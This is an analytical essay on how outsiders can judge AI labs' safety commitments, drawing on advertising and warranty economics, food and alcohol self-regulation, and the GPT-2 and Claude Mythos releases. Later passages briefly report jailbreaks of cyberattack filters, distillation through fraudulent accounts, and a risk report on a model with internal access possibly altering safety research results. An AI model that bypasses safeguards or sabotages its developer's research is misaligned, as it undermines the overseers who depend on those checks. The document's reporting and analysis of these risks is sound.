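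The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy objected that if the expense itself were the message, companies should announce how much they spend on advertising, and almost none do. AI companies differ a little, since they sometimes tell the public what a safety decision cost them.

In several laboratory experiments, people took higher advertising spending as a sign that the maker had confidence in the product, until the amount seemed excessive. At that point, some inferred that the maker was desperate.

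Running shoe advertising offers a more useful lesson for AI, because it became a better guide to quality once somebody independent had measured the quality. Archibald, Haulman and Moody compared the advertising of 178 brands with the quality rankings in a runners' magazine and found that the correlation became significantly stronger after the magazine published its rankings. Bagwell suggests that makers of highly ranked shoes were eager to publicize the results.

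### Buyers of AI find out about the wrong faults

Repeat customers of AI companies quickly discover whether a model writes working code or invents facts, so an expensive launch may be some evidence that the company expects its model to be useful. But those customers learn almost nothing from daily use about whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Suppose a careless lab has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year and a careful lab a 0.1% chance. A year without a catastrophe is 99% likely for the first and 99.9% likely for the second, a likelihood ratio of about 1.01. After ten such years the ratio is still only about 1.09. An outsider who initially thought a lab was 40% likely to be careful should now think it 42% likely.

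In the soap example, a good product satisfies 80% of buyers and a bad one 20%, so a satisfied purchase is four times as likely if the product is good. It would take about 153 quiet years to learn as much about the lab, and by then both the company and the model would have changed.

In Nelson's argument, advertising works as a signal because a bad seller loses its customers once they try the product, so it can't afford the campaign. A careless AI lab's customers stay, since nothing has gone wrong that they can see. If the lab spends $50 million on a safety institute, it can benefit from the improved reputation for as long as a careful lab would, so this mechanism can't distinguish the two.

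Smaller accidents and independent tests can supply some of the missing feedback, and users sometimes discover that a model's safeguards are easy to get around. Such evidence appears more often than catastrophes do and is therefore more informative, but only if someone reports it and if labs with more small failures are also more likely to have large ones.

### Why a warranty is better than a budget

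A warranty can signal quality even if customers never buy again. Suppose a repair costs $200, and a good washing machine has a 5% chance of failing within the warranty period while a bad one has a 30% chance. Free repairs would cost the good maker an average of $10 a machine and the bad maker $60. If buyers will pay $40 more for a machine with a warranty, only the good maker gains by offering one. The cost of a warranty depends on how reliable the machines are, which is what buyers want to know, but the cost of advertising doesn't.

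AI commitments can be sorted by asking whether the company pays more when its model turns out to be unsafe.

| Commitment | Does an unsafe model cost the company more? | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to outside safety researchers | No | Advertising budget |
| A campaign about the company's concern for safety | No | Advertising budget |
| Rewards for outsiders who find serious flaws | Yes, for each flaw they report | Warranty |
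| Paying customers' legal costs if a model's output gets them sued | Yes, but it protects only customers | Warranty |
| A deposit that the company loses if an outside tester finds a specified failure | Yes | Warranty |
| A promise not to release a model above a stated level of danger | Only if someone else can measure the level | Warranty with the seller as judge |

Grants can still do a great deal of good, even though they prove little about the company that makes them.

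Companies offer real warranties where they can estimate the risk. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay any damages, as long as the customers had used the built-in filters. The promise is evidence of how Microsoft rated its chances in copyright cases. But the people whom a dangerous model could hurt most are often not customers, and no contract covers them.

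A warranty shows what the seller believes, which may be wrong. A washing machine maker can estimate failures from its repair records, but a lab has no record of past catastrophes, so one that mistakenly thinks its model is harmless will make the promise as readily as one that has tested it carefully. The promise is also worth no more than the company's assets. A lab worth $100 billion that caused $1 trillion of harm could pay for at most a tenth of the damage, so the warranty would give it no reason to consider the rest. Warranty-like commitments are therefore most convincing for frequent, moderate failures, such as a safeguard that testers can bypass, and for the largest harms they mostly show that the company is willing to be judged on smaller ones.

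A maker that writes its own warranty can define failure so narrowly that hardly any machine qualifies. The record of food and alcohol companies is most relevant to this problem.

### What food and alcohol companies promised

In the mid-2000s, food companies faced the threat of regulation and pressure over childhood obesity. In the United States, several of the largest joined the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative, which the Better Business Bureau set up in 2006. They pledged to advertise only healthier products to children under 12 or not to advertise to them at all. Companies in Europe and elsewhere made similar pledges.

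Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein (2013) reviewed the evidence in *The Impact of Initiatives to Limit the Advertising of Food and Beverage Products to Children*. Industry-sponsored reports showed very high compliance with the voluntary codes, but peer-reviewed studies found that children in several countries still saw a great deal of advertising for unhealthy food. The reviewers concluded that following the codes may not be enough to reduce this advertising.

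Industry reports usually assessed whether companies had kept their pledges, while independent researchers measured what children saw. Both findings can be correct if the pledges cover only a small part of what children watch.

Many US companies applied their pledge only to programmes whose audience was at least 35% children under 12. Suppose a cartoon has 1 million viewers, 40% of them under 12, and a family talent show has 10 million, 15% of them under 12. The pledge covers the cartoon, with its 400,000 children, but not the talent show, with its 1.5 million. A company could move all its sweets advertising from the cartoon to the talent show, reach almost four times as many children and still report full compliance.

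The companies also decided what "healthier" meant, each using its own nutrition standard until the initiative introduced a common one at the end of 2013. Kunkel, Castonguay and Filer (2015) applied an outside standard in *Evaluating Industry Self-Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* and found that 80.5% of the foods advertised to children on television in 2013 were in the poorest nutritional category, with no significant improvement since the pledges began.

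Alcohol companies' marketing codes have a similar history. *Industry Self-Regulation of Alcohol Marketing* (Noel, Babor and Robaina, 2017) reviewed 96 publications. All 19 studies that evaluated a particular code, and all 25 others that analysed advertisements, found content that could harm children or adolescents. Young people's exposure to alcohol advertising grew over time even as companies complied better with their audience limits.

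The American limit helps explain how both could happen. The main US codes let companies advertise where at least 71.6% of the audience is 21 or older, roughly that age group's share of the population in the 2010 census. An advertisement could therefore reach people under 21 in proportion to their share of the population and still comply.

The independent researchers were not neutral either. Many work in public health and favour binding rules, and Lobstein worked for an association that campaigns against obesity. Deciding what content is harmful also takes some judgment, so a strict reviewer will find more of it. But it is hard to blame bias for the finding that exposure rose as compliance improved, because the researchers accepted that compliance had improved by the companies' own measure.

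Later work gives some support to mandatory rules. Boyland and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Review of the Effect of Policies to Restrict the Marketing of Foods and Non-alcoholic Beverages to Which Children Are Exposed*, reviewed 44 observational studies of voluntary and mandatory policies. They concluded that policies can limit food marketing to children and that governments should prefer mandatory ones, but they rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low for every outcome.

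Readers of an AI lab's report that it has complied with its own safety framework should first ask how much of the danger the framework covers, then how well the company followed it. A promise about public release does not cover a model that only the company's own staff use. A promise to test every "major" new model depends on who decides which models are major, and a lab can ship a series of small upgrades that add up to a large one. If the company chooses the tests, the pass mark and the models that count, it can report full compliance while giving up very little, so even a careless lab would be willing to do it.

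The comparison makes AI labs look easier to check than they are. Kunkel and colleagues needed no company's permission to do their study, because anyone can record a television broadcast and look up what is in a breakfast cereal. Outsiders cannot see what a lab does with an unreleased model, so a researcher who suspects that a safety framework has a gap like the talent show usually has to ask the company for the evidence.

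## Finding other reasons a lab might withhold a model

Outsiders can list the reasons a lab might have for withholding a model and check each one against what happened. Withholding a model can bring a lab press coverage, free up scarce computer chips or improve its relations with government. Each of these gains offsets some of what the lab loses by withholding the model, and if together they outweigh the loss, a careless lab will withhold it too.

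For each possible motive, an outsider can ask what the company would have done if that were its main reason, and whether a company sincerely worried about harm would have done the same. A loud announcement is consistent with both a publicity stunt and an honest warning, but a claim that fails as soon as someone tests it fits a stunt much better.

Anthropic's decision on 7 April 2026 not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview is a good practice case. The company published more than 200 pages about the model, outsiders tested it, and critics proposed several rival explanations for the decision within weeks.

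### What Anthropic did on 7 April 2026

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that turned out to be unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the programs that use a flaw to crash or take over a computer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives these abilities as the main reason for not offering the model to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), written on the company's behalf, explains that a limited release would let defenders start repairing the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

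Anthropic gave the model to a limited group under its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants could use the model only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they fed into the model and $125 per million it produced.

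The company promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. It wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available but hoped eventually to offer models of the same class widely, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. A footnote in the system card states that the decision "does not stem from" the policy's requirements. Under the policy, Anthropic assessed whether the model could help make chemical or biological weapons, act against Anthropic's intentions or automate research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. The system card covers cyberattacks, the danger that led Anthropic to withhold the model, in a separate chapter.

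A lab's voluntary decision to withhold a model is better evidence of its motives than a compulsory one, but worse evidence of what it will do later. Anthropic could release its next model with the same abilities without breaking any written promise, and outsiders had no published threshold they could use to check its decision in April.

The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks when it released a significantly more capable model. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that the company failed to do this on time. Anthropic said in its announcement that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

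### Whether the danger was real

If Mythos Preview had been no better at attacking computers than models already on sale, withholding it would have prevented little harm, so safety would not have explained the decision. Anthropic's evidence that it was better came from a test in which Carlini and colleagues gave it flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

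The British government's AI Security Institute describes its own tests of the model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Some were "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model has to break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

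The institute also built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and completed a second simulation, which the April version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10.

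Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally capable, but several of their comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners never received. Some of the index's scores come from the developers' own reports, so it is not fully independent.

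The index mostly measures skill at writing exploits, and the evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of free use, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with that much use. In curl, a heavily checked program for moving data across the internet, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools.

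The security company AISLE also showed that small, cheap models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had advertised. Fortune (2026) pointed out that AISLE's researchers already knew which pieces of code contained the flaws and gave the models only those pieces, whereas Anthropic's researchers had Mythos Preview search whole programs.

Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) that the public had seen only the model's successes. Anthropic had reported that outside contractors agreed exactly with the model's ratings of flaws' severity in 89% of 198 cases, but it had not disclosed how often the unfiltered model raised false alarms. A model that produces thousands of false alarms is less useful to an unskilled attacker, because skilled people still have to sort through them.

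Carlini and colleagues did make it possible to check some of their claims later. More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, and describing them would have helped attackers, so the researchers published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from documents about the flaws. Anthropic is supposed to publish each document once the flaw's disclosure period ends. Anyone can then recompute the code to confirm that the company had the document in April and has not altered it since. A company that had invented its results would risk exposure when the documents were due.

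Together, the tests make a bluff very unlikely. They support the claim that the model can develop exploits, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) names that ability as one of Anthropic's main reasons for the limited rollout. But a company with a dangerous model may still withhold it for some other reason.

### What each rival explanation predicts

| Possible main reason | What outsiders would expect to see | Would a sincerely worried company do the same? |
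|---|---|---|
| Publicity | A dramatic announcement, with claims that fail when others test them | It might be dramatic, but its claims should hold up |
| Scarce computing capacity | Strained service on existing models, and a wider release when new chips arrive | Its service could be strained too, but new chips alone would not lead it to release |
| High prices for few customers | Access for those who pay most, at a price that stays high | No, it would choose the organisations with the most to protect |
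| Protection against copying | Tight control over who uses the model, and barriers to copying in any later version | Yes, because a copy could be as dangerous as the original |
| Legal exposure | Contracts that shift the blame to users, and lobbying against liability | Perhaps, since it would also want to avoid lawsuits |
| Influence on government | Private offers to officials, in return for concessions | It would warn officials but would not need concessions |

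### Publicity

Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, was among the first to make this argument. Six days after the announcement, his *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* called it "very much a PR play" that had worked. He also accepted that the new models could write effective exploits without human help. Four days later, he and Lie described withholding the model as "evidence of seriousness".

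OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was harsher. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he compared Anthropic to a company that builds a bomb and then sells shelters for $100 million to customers of its choosing. Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, and he granted that some of the safety concerns were real. His figure is also misleading, because Anthropic's announcement offered $100 million worth of free use.

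Within a week, OpenAI announced that it would not release its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to the general public either. Schneier presumed that OpenAI was annoyed by the good press Anthropic had received and wanted some for itself. If he was right, OpenAI copied Anthropic for the publicity, and we can infer less about either company from its decision to withhold a model.

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus noted that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the announcement, and that two months later the company sold a public version with added safeguards. The higher valuation is weak evidence of a commercial motive for withholding the model, because investors would also have paid more for a company that had released a much stronger model. The quick public release could mean either that the danger had been exaggerated or that the safeguards were ready.

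A desire for publicity explains how Anthropic announced its decision to withhold Mythos Preview better than it explains the decision. Anthropic would have had plenty of attention if it had sold the model with the same test results. Withholding it added a story about danger and responsibility, which was valuable to a company that markets itself on safety.

### Scarce chips

Ben Thompson made the strongest commercial argument in his business newsletter, Stratechery. In *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, he argued that Anthropic was already short of computing capacity for the models it was selling. Chips running Mythos Preview could not run anything else, and subscribers paying a flat fee would have used the model heavily.

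A chip shortage can make withholding a model a much smaller sacrifice than it looks. Suppose Mythos Preview would have earned $100 million, but only by taking chips away from models that were earning $80 million. Withholding it then costs the company $20 million, which a careless lab might easily accept in exchange for the publicity.

Some of the evidence is consistent with a shortage of computing capacity. Thompson described a weekend of complaints on X alleging that Anthropic had made Claude worse to save capacity. In late April the company wanted to expand access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to about 120, and the White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials worried about misuse and about whether Anthropic had the capacity to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own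 use. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* adds that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, was among the officials who believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors.

"Compute is not a constraint," an Anthropic spokesperson said, as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). This denial does not refute Thompson, because the spokesperson was answering a question about adding some 70 organisations, and a company might have enough chips for that but far too few to serve millions of people.

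The free use that Anthropic offered is harder to reconcile with a severe chip shortage. At its announced prices, the $100 million it offered would buy 800 billion output tokens. A company desperate for chips would be unlikely to give that much away, and it could have limited demand by charging everyone a very high price. Still, serving 50 organisations takes far fewer chips than serving the public, and no outsider knows how much spare capacity Anthropic had. A shortage remains the hardest rival explanation to dismiss. Anthropic's capacity plans from March 2026 would be better evidence than any public statement.

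### High prices and copying

Thompson also noted that Anthropic had limited the model to companies able and willing to pay. Several of the launch partners, including Amazon and Google, are investors in Anthropic. But these firms also run much of the world's software, so a company that cared only about security would have chosen many of the same partners. It would also have included people who could not pay, as Anthropic did when it invited maintainers of open-source software to apply for access.

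Later prices count against this explanation. *Behold Mythos!* gives the price of the public version, Claude Fable 5, as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which is 40% of Anthropic's price for Mythos Preview. A company that mainly wanted to charge a few customers a high price would be very unlikely to undercut itself nine weeks later. The comparison is imperfect because the public version's filters flag requests about cybersecurity, which makes it less useful to the original partners.

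Thompson's other argument was that keeping Mythos Preview away from anonymous users would protect the price Anthropic could charge for it against distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

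Anthropic clearly worries about copying, and the filters on its public version also flag attempts at distillation. But it kept selling its other models while the copying continued, so copying alone had not been enough to make it withhold one. The desire to prevent copying is also nearly impossible to separate from concern for safety. If Mythos Preview could help criminals break into hospitals, a copy without safeguards could too, so a company would want to prevent copying whether it cared only about profit or only about hospitals.

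### Lawsuits

Hardly anyone argued that Anthropic withheld the model because it was afraid of being sued. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, listed legal exposure among possible reasons for such a decision but offered no evidence. The idea is plausible. For regulatory purposes, Anthropic counts an incident that causes $1 billion of financial damage as catastrophic, and a widespread cyberattack could cause that much. Fortune reported that in the same month, OpenAI and Anthropic were on opposite sides of a debate in Illinois over liability for disasters caused by AI.

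Outsiders have little evidence of whether fear of lawsuits led a lab to withhold a model. Anthropic's announcement sets out what partners may do with the model, but not who would pay if a partner caused damage. Fear of lawsuits still matters when inferring from a lab's decision to withhold that it is careful, because a court would charge a careless lab as much as a careful one. In the first worked example, where a careful lab withholds and a careless one releases, an expected legal bill of $40 million from a release would make the careless lab withhold too.

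### Influence in Washington

Anthropic had an unusual reason to want the government's goodwill. Earlier in 2026, its talks with the Pentagon broke down because it would not let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for foreign adversaries.

Mythos Preview quickly changed Anthropic's position. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that by 16 April the White House was discussing how federal agencies could use the model, despite the effort to blacklist the company. The next day, ten days after the model was announced, Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had met Anthropic's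 chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic had also written in April that it was discussing the model's capabilities with US officials.

A public release would also have interested these officials, since their concern was the model's abilities. But withholding the model let Anthropic control who could use it, so officials who wanted access had to negotiate. This gave Anthropic an advantage in its dispute with the Pentagon.

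The influence explanation fits less well with what Anthropic did next. All eleven launch partners were private organisations, and the company kept fighting the Pentagon in court. It then asked to add companies that the White House did not want included. The attention also hurt Anthropic. In June, PBS reported, the administration imposed export restrictions after hearing that researchers had got around the public version's safeguards, and Anthropic cut off all users of its two newest models. Anthropic may still have hoped to gain, because companies can miscalculate. But nobody has produced evidence of an offer made in return for a concession, so influence looks more like a welcome effect than the main reason.

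### How mixed motives muddle the evidence

Several explanations may be true at once. Anthropic probably believed the model was dangerous, but it may also have been short of chips, and withholding the model brought it attention and access to officials. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, found the security risks credible and thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson also came to accept that the cautious rollout had been justified. Both judgments are compatible with commercial motives. Outsiders see only the decision, so they have to guess how much each reason contributed.

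Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole analysed this problem in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006). In their model, people differ in how much they care about doing good and about money, and observers see only their actions. When a good deed pays nothing, doing it is fairly strong evidence of generosity. A payment attracts people who want the money, so the deed becomes weaker evidence of generosity for everyone who does it, including those who would have done it for nothing. Some of those people may then stop, because they did it partly to be seen as generous, and the payment can therefore reduce the number of good deeds. Praise can have the same effect if people differ in how much they want to be admired.

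*Muddled Information* (Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik, 2019) models a related problem. Each person in the model has a "natural action", what they would do if nobody were judging them, and a "gaming ability", how easily they can do more than that to impress others. As people gain more from making a good impression, their behaviour reveals more about gaming ability and less about natural action.

Suppose that 40 of 100 labs are careful, and that half of the careful labs and half of the careless ones are good at turning a safety decision into favourable press. At first the press ignores such decisions. All 40 careful labs withhold a dangerous model and no careless lab does, so an outsider can tell that any lab withholding a model is careful. Then the press begins to reward restraint, and the 30 careless labs that are good at publicity start withholding models too. Now 70 labs withhold, of which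 40 (57%) are careful and 50 (71%) are good at publicity. The careful labs have not changed their behaviour, but withholding a model is now weaker evidence of care and is also evidence of skill with the press.

Frankel and Kartik also found that showing people's behaviour to a new audience can make it less informative to the existing one. In 2022 almost nobody outside Anthropic knew that it was holding back Claude, but in April 2026 the audience included reporters, customers, investors and the White House. A regulator who only wants to know how careful Anthropic is would have learned more if fewer other people had been watching.

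A company with mixed motives may still be sincere, but to predict what it will do next, an outsider needs to know whether concern about harm alone would have led it to withhold the model. The best evidence would come from a case, unlike the one in April 2026, in which the company's other motives favour release. For example, it might keep a dangerous model off the market despite having plenty of chips, much to gain financially and little press interest.

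If a careful lab in Anthropic's position would have withheld Mythos Preview 90% of the time and a careless lab 50%, the likelihood ratio is 1.8, and an outsider who thought it 40% likely that Anthropic was careful should move to 55%. Someone who doubts that Anthropic was short of chips might put the careless lab's figure at 30%, and would then move from 40% to 67%. These percentages are guesses, but they show that people who accept the same test results can reasonably reach different conclusions about Anthropic if they disagree about how many chips it had.

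### A withheld model that its maker still uses

A company that keeps a model from the public can still use the model itself. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. It first spent 24 hours reviewing how the model behaved, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had never done such a review before an internal launch.

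Withholding a model from the public therefore prevents only some of the harm it could do. It makes it harder for a criminal to use the model against a hospital, but it does not stop the model from misbehaving on its developer's computers, or stop the developer from using it to build a more powerful one. Even the protection against outside misuse was incomplete in this case, because a handful of unauthorised users in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

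Anthropic acknowledged both dangers. It published a separate risk report, focused on Mythos Preview, about the harm a model with powerful access inside an organisation could do, for example by altering the results of safety research. It judged the overall risk to be very low but higher than for its earlier models. On the second danger, it concluded that Mythos Preview could not compress two years of research progress into one, but with less confidence than for any previous model.

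A lab also gives up less by withholding a model if its staff can still use it. The lab loses sales, but its engineers still have the strongest tool available, and its competitors can neither buy the tool nor easily copy it. A careless lab that wanted to pull ahead might prefer this arrangement to a public release. Outsiders should therefore ask which activities the company has limited: training the model, letting staff use it, sharing it with partners, or only selling it to the public. Mythos Preview was under a strict limit on public sale, a looser one on partners and, after a one-day review, few visible limits on staff. If a company stopped its staff from using a dangerous model, that would be stronger evidence of care than keeping it from customers, because the company would give up the advantage a careless lab would most want to keep.

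## Reading the stages of a staged release

A company that withholds a model often releases some version of it later. In a staged release, the company makes a model available in steps, to more users or with more abilities each time. At each step it decides when to proceed, who gets access and what to block, and outsiders can examine those decisions.

Staged releases have no standard timetable. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the gaps between stages are meant for monitoring misuse and studying possible harms, which generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Outsiders can also cut the process short, as in 2022, when someone leaked the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, 12 days after Stability AI began offering it as a hosted service.

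### Five features that carry information

A careless lab can release a model in stages as easily as a careful one, so a staged release alone is weak evidence of care. Five features can help tell careless labs from careful ones, although each is easy to imitate.

| Feature | The cheap imitation | What a convincing imitation would cost |
|---|---|---|
| A condition for the next stage, published in advance | Wording so loose that any result satisfies it | A delayed or cancelled release whenever the model fails a test that outsiders can check |
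| Evidence published at each stage | Only the tests that support a decision already made | Embarrassment, when outside testers publish what they find |
| A delay that ends when the condition is met, whatever rivals do | Declaring the condition met on the day a rival ships | Sales lost to the rival for as long as the lab keeps waiting |
| Access decided by risk, not by payment | Calling the best customers "trusted" | Revenue from paying customers whom the lab turns away |
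| Safeguards that cost sales | Weak filters, or filters that mainly hinder competitors | Revenue from legitimate users whom the filters block |

Suppose a lab promises to release its model once outside testers have tried for 100 hours to break its safeguards and failed. If careful labs pass this test 80% of the time and careless labs 30%, a careful lab is about 2.7 times as likely to pass. An outsider who thought the lab was 40% likely to be careful should raise that to 64% after a pass. If the lab runs the test itself and decides what counts as a break, both kinds of lab will report a pass, so the outsider learns nothing from the result.

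Timing is harder to interpret because even a careful lab has less reason to wait once a rival has released its model, as when ChatGPT came out before Claude. A lab can remove this ambiguity by announcing beforehand that it will reconsider waiting once a comparable model is public. Without such an announcement, outsiders learn the most when a lab keeps waiting after a rival's release, because that is when it loses the most by waiting.

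### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. Its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such a system to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI published a version about one-twelfth the size of the full model and withheld the training data and training code.

The announcement set no condition for releasing more. OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy publicly in six months, and said it was not sure the decision was right. It introduced the term "staged release" in an update that May.

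| 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and sample texts |
| May | 355 million | Many sample texts from all four sizes of the model, and a simple program for detecting them |
| August | 774 million | A report with partners' early results, and a template contract for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a stronger detector |

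Between stages, four universities and research centres studied the model under agreements with OpenAI. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of its writing. The average scores OpenAI reported, out of 10, were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model.

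A lab that compares each version only with the last one can reach any level of danger if its steps are small enough. The step OpenAI had already taken in August added 0.65 points, more than three times as much as the final step.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found it could produce consistent propaganda for four different ideologies. Detection remained poor. In August OpenAI wrote that a practical detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. In November its best detector was about 95% accurate on text from the full model, and the company acknowledged that this was not enough on its own.

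OpenAI said in August that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to release the full model. It then released the model despite the Middlebury finding. It had never said what result would stop the release, so outsiders cannot tell whether that finding came close. If OpenAI had promised in August to wait for a 99.9% detector, it would have had to break the promise or keep waiting.

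OpenAI relied mainly on the absence of visible misuse. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) described how the company monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2, mostly with little technical understanding, and attributed the talk to press coverage of the announcement. They could not observe skilled groups such as state agencies in the same way, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model. The monitoring was therefore much more reassuring about amateurs than about such groups.

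Many machine learning researchers thought the exercise was hype. François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, called it a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI was hinting at dangers without backing them up. People working on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision, according to CSET's *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*.

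Some critics questioned whether the staged release was useful. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, who had helped build and publish a copy, argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had also released a language model in stages, praised OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Both comments appear in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

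OpenAI's publications after February count against the hype theory. A lab that wanted only attention would have wanted GPT-2 to keep looking dangerous, but Solaiman and colleagues reported that the threat from less skilled attackers was not as immediate as OpenAI had thought. The company also kept to its plan in the autumn, when other organisations had already released larger models.

However, OpenAI gave up very little by waiting. It did not start selling access to its language models until 2020, so R, the revenue it lost by withholding, was close to zero. A careless lab could have done the same staged release with some staff time and received four rounds of press coverage. The GPT-2 release is therefore reasonable evidence that OpenAI took the problem of publication seriously in 2019, but poor evidence of how it would behave once a delay cost it sales.

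OpenAI concluded that staged release, combined with sharing models privately with researchers, would be an important part of responsible publication. Solaiman and colleagues also called for three things that had been missing: a principled way to weigh benefits against harms before publication, easier legal arrangements with outside researchers, and communication between labs. They wanted that communication because OpenAI had mostly been unable to find out how far others had got in copying its work.

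### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, two months after withholding Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on sale to the public with filters that block risky requests. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without the filters against cyberattacks, and Anthropic offered it only to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

In April 2026, Anthropic said more about what would have to happen next than OpenAI did in February 2019. It made a wider release depend on better safeguards and, in the passage Willison quoted, said it would first try new safeguards on an Opus model, which posed less risk. It appears to have done so, since Opus 4.6 had no filters that blocked cyberattack requests and its successors, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, did. But the April statement named no test that the safeguards had to pass, so only Anthropic could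 decide when they were ready.

The underlying model had become more dangerous in the meantime. In a Firefox test that Anthropic reported, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The case for releasing Fable 5 therefore depended almost entirely on its filters.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) states that a general release would require highly robust safeguards, which Anthropic and all other developers it knew of "have yet to develop". At the launch on 9 June, Anthropic described its safeguards as "robust enough for a general release".

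The two statements could be reconciled if Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise on 2 June, then launched with ones that were strong but imprecise. That does not fully explain why the company described robustness itself as missing. Anthropic can hardly have invented the filters in a week, since it later wrote that it had doubled the staff working on them in the month before launch. Either the 2 June announcement was out of date when it appeared, or Anthropic accepted a lower standard than it had described. Outsiders could have told which was true if Anthropic had published the threshold its safeguards had to meet.

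#### How well the filters worked

The cyberattack filter uses a small detector to read the model's internal activity in every conversation. The detector passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which decides whether to block it. When something is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Other filters cover biology, chemistry, and attempts to train a competing model on Fable 5's answers.

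Anthropic's system card for the two models describes several attempts to break the cyberattack filter. A jailbreak is a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most or all dangerous tasks of a given type.

| Tester | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of short attack tasks, against 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 |
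| Public bug bounty, about 1,000 hours | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, no universal one |
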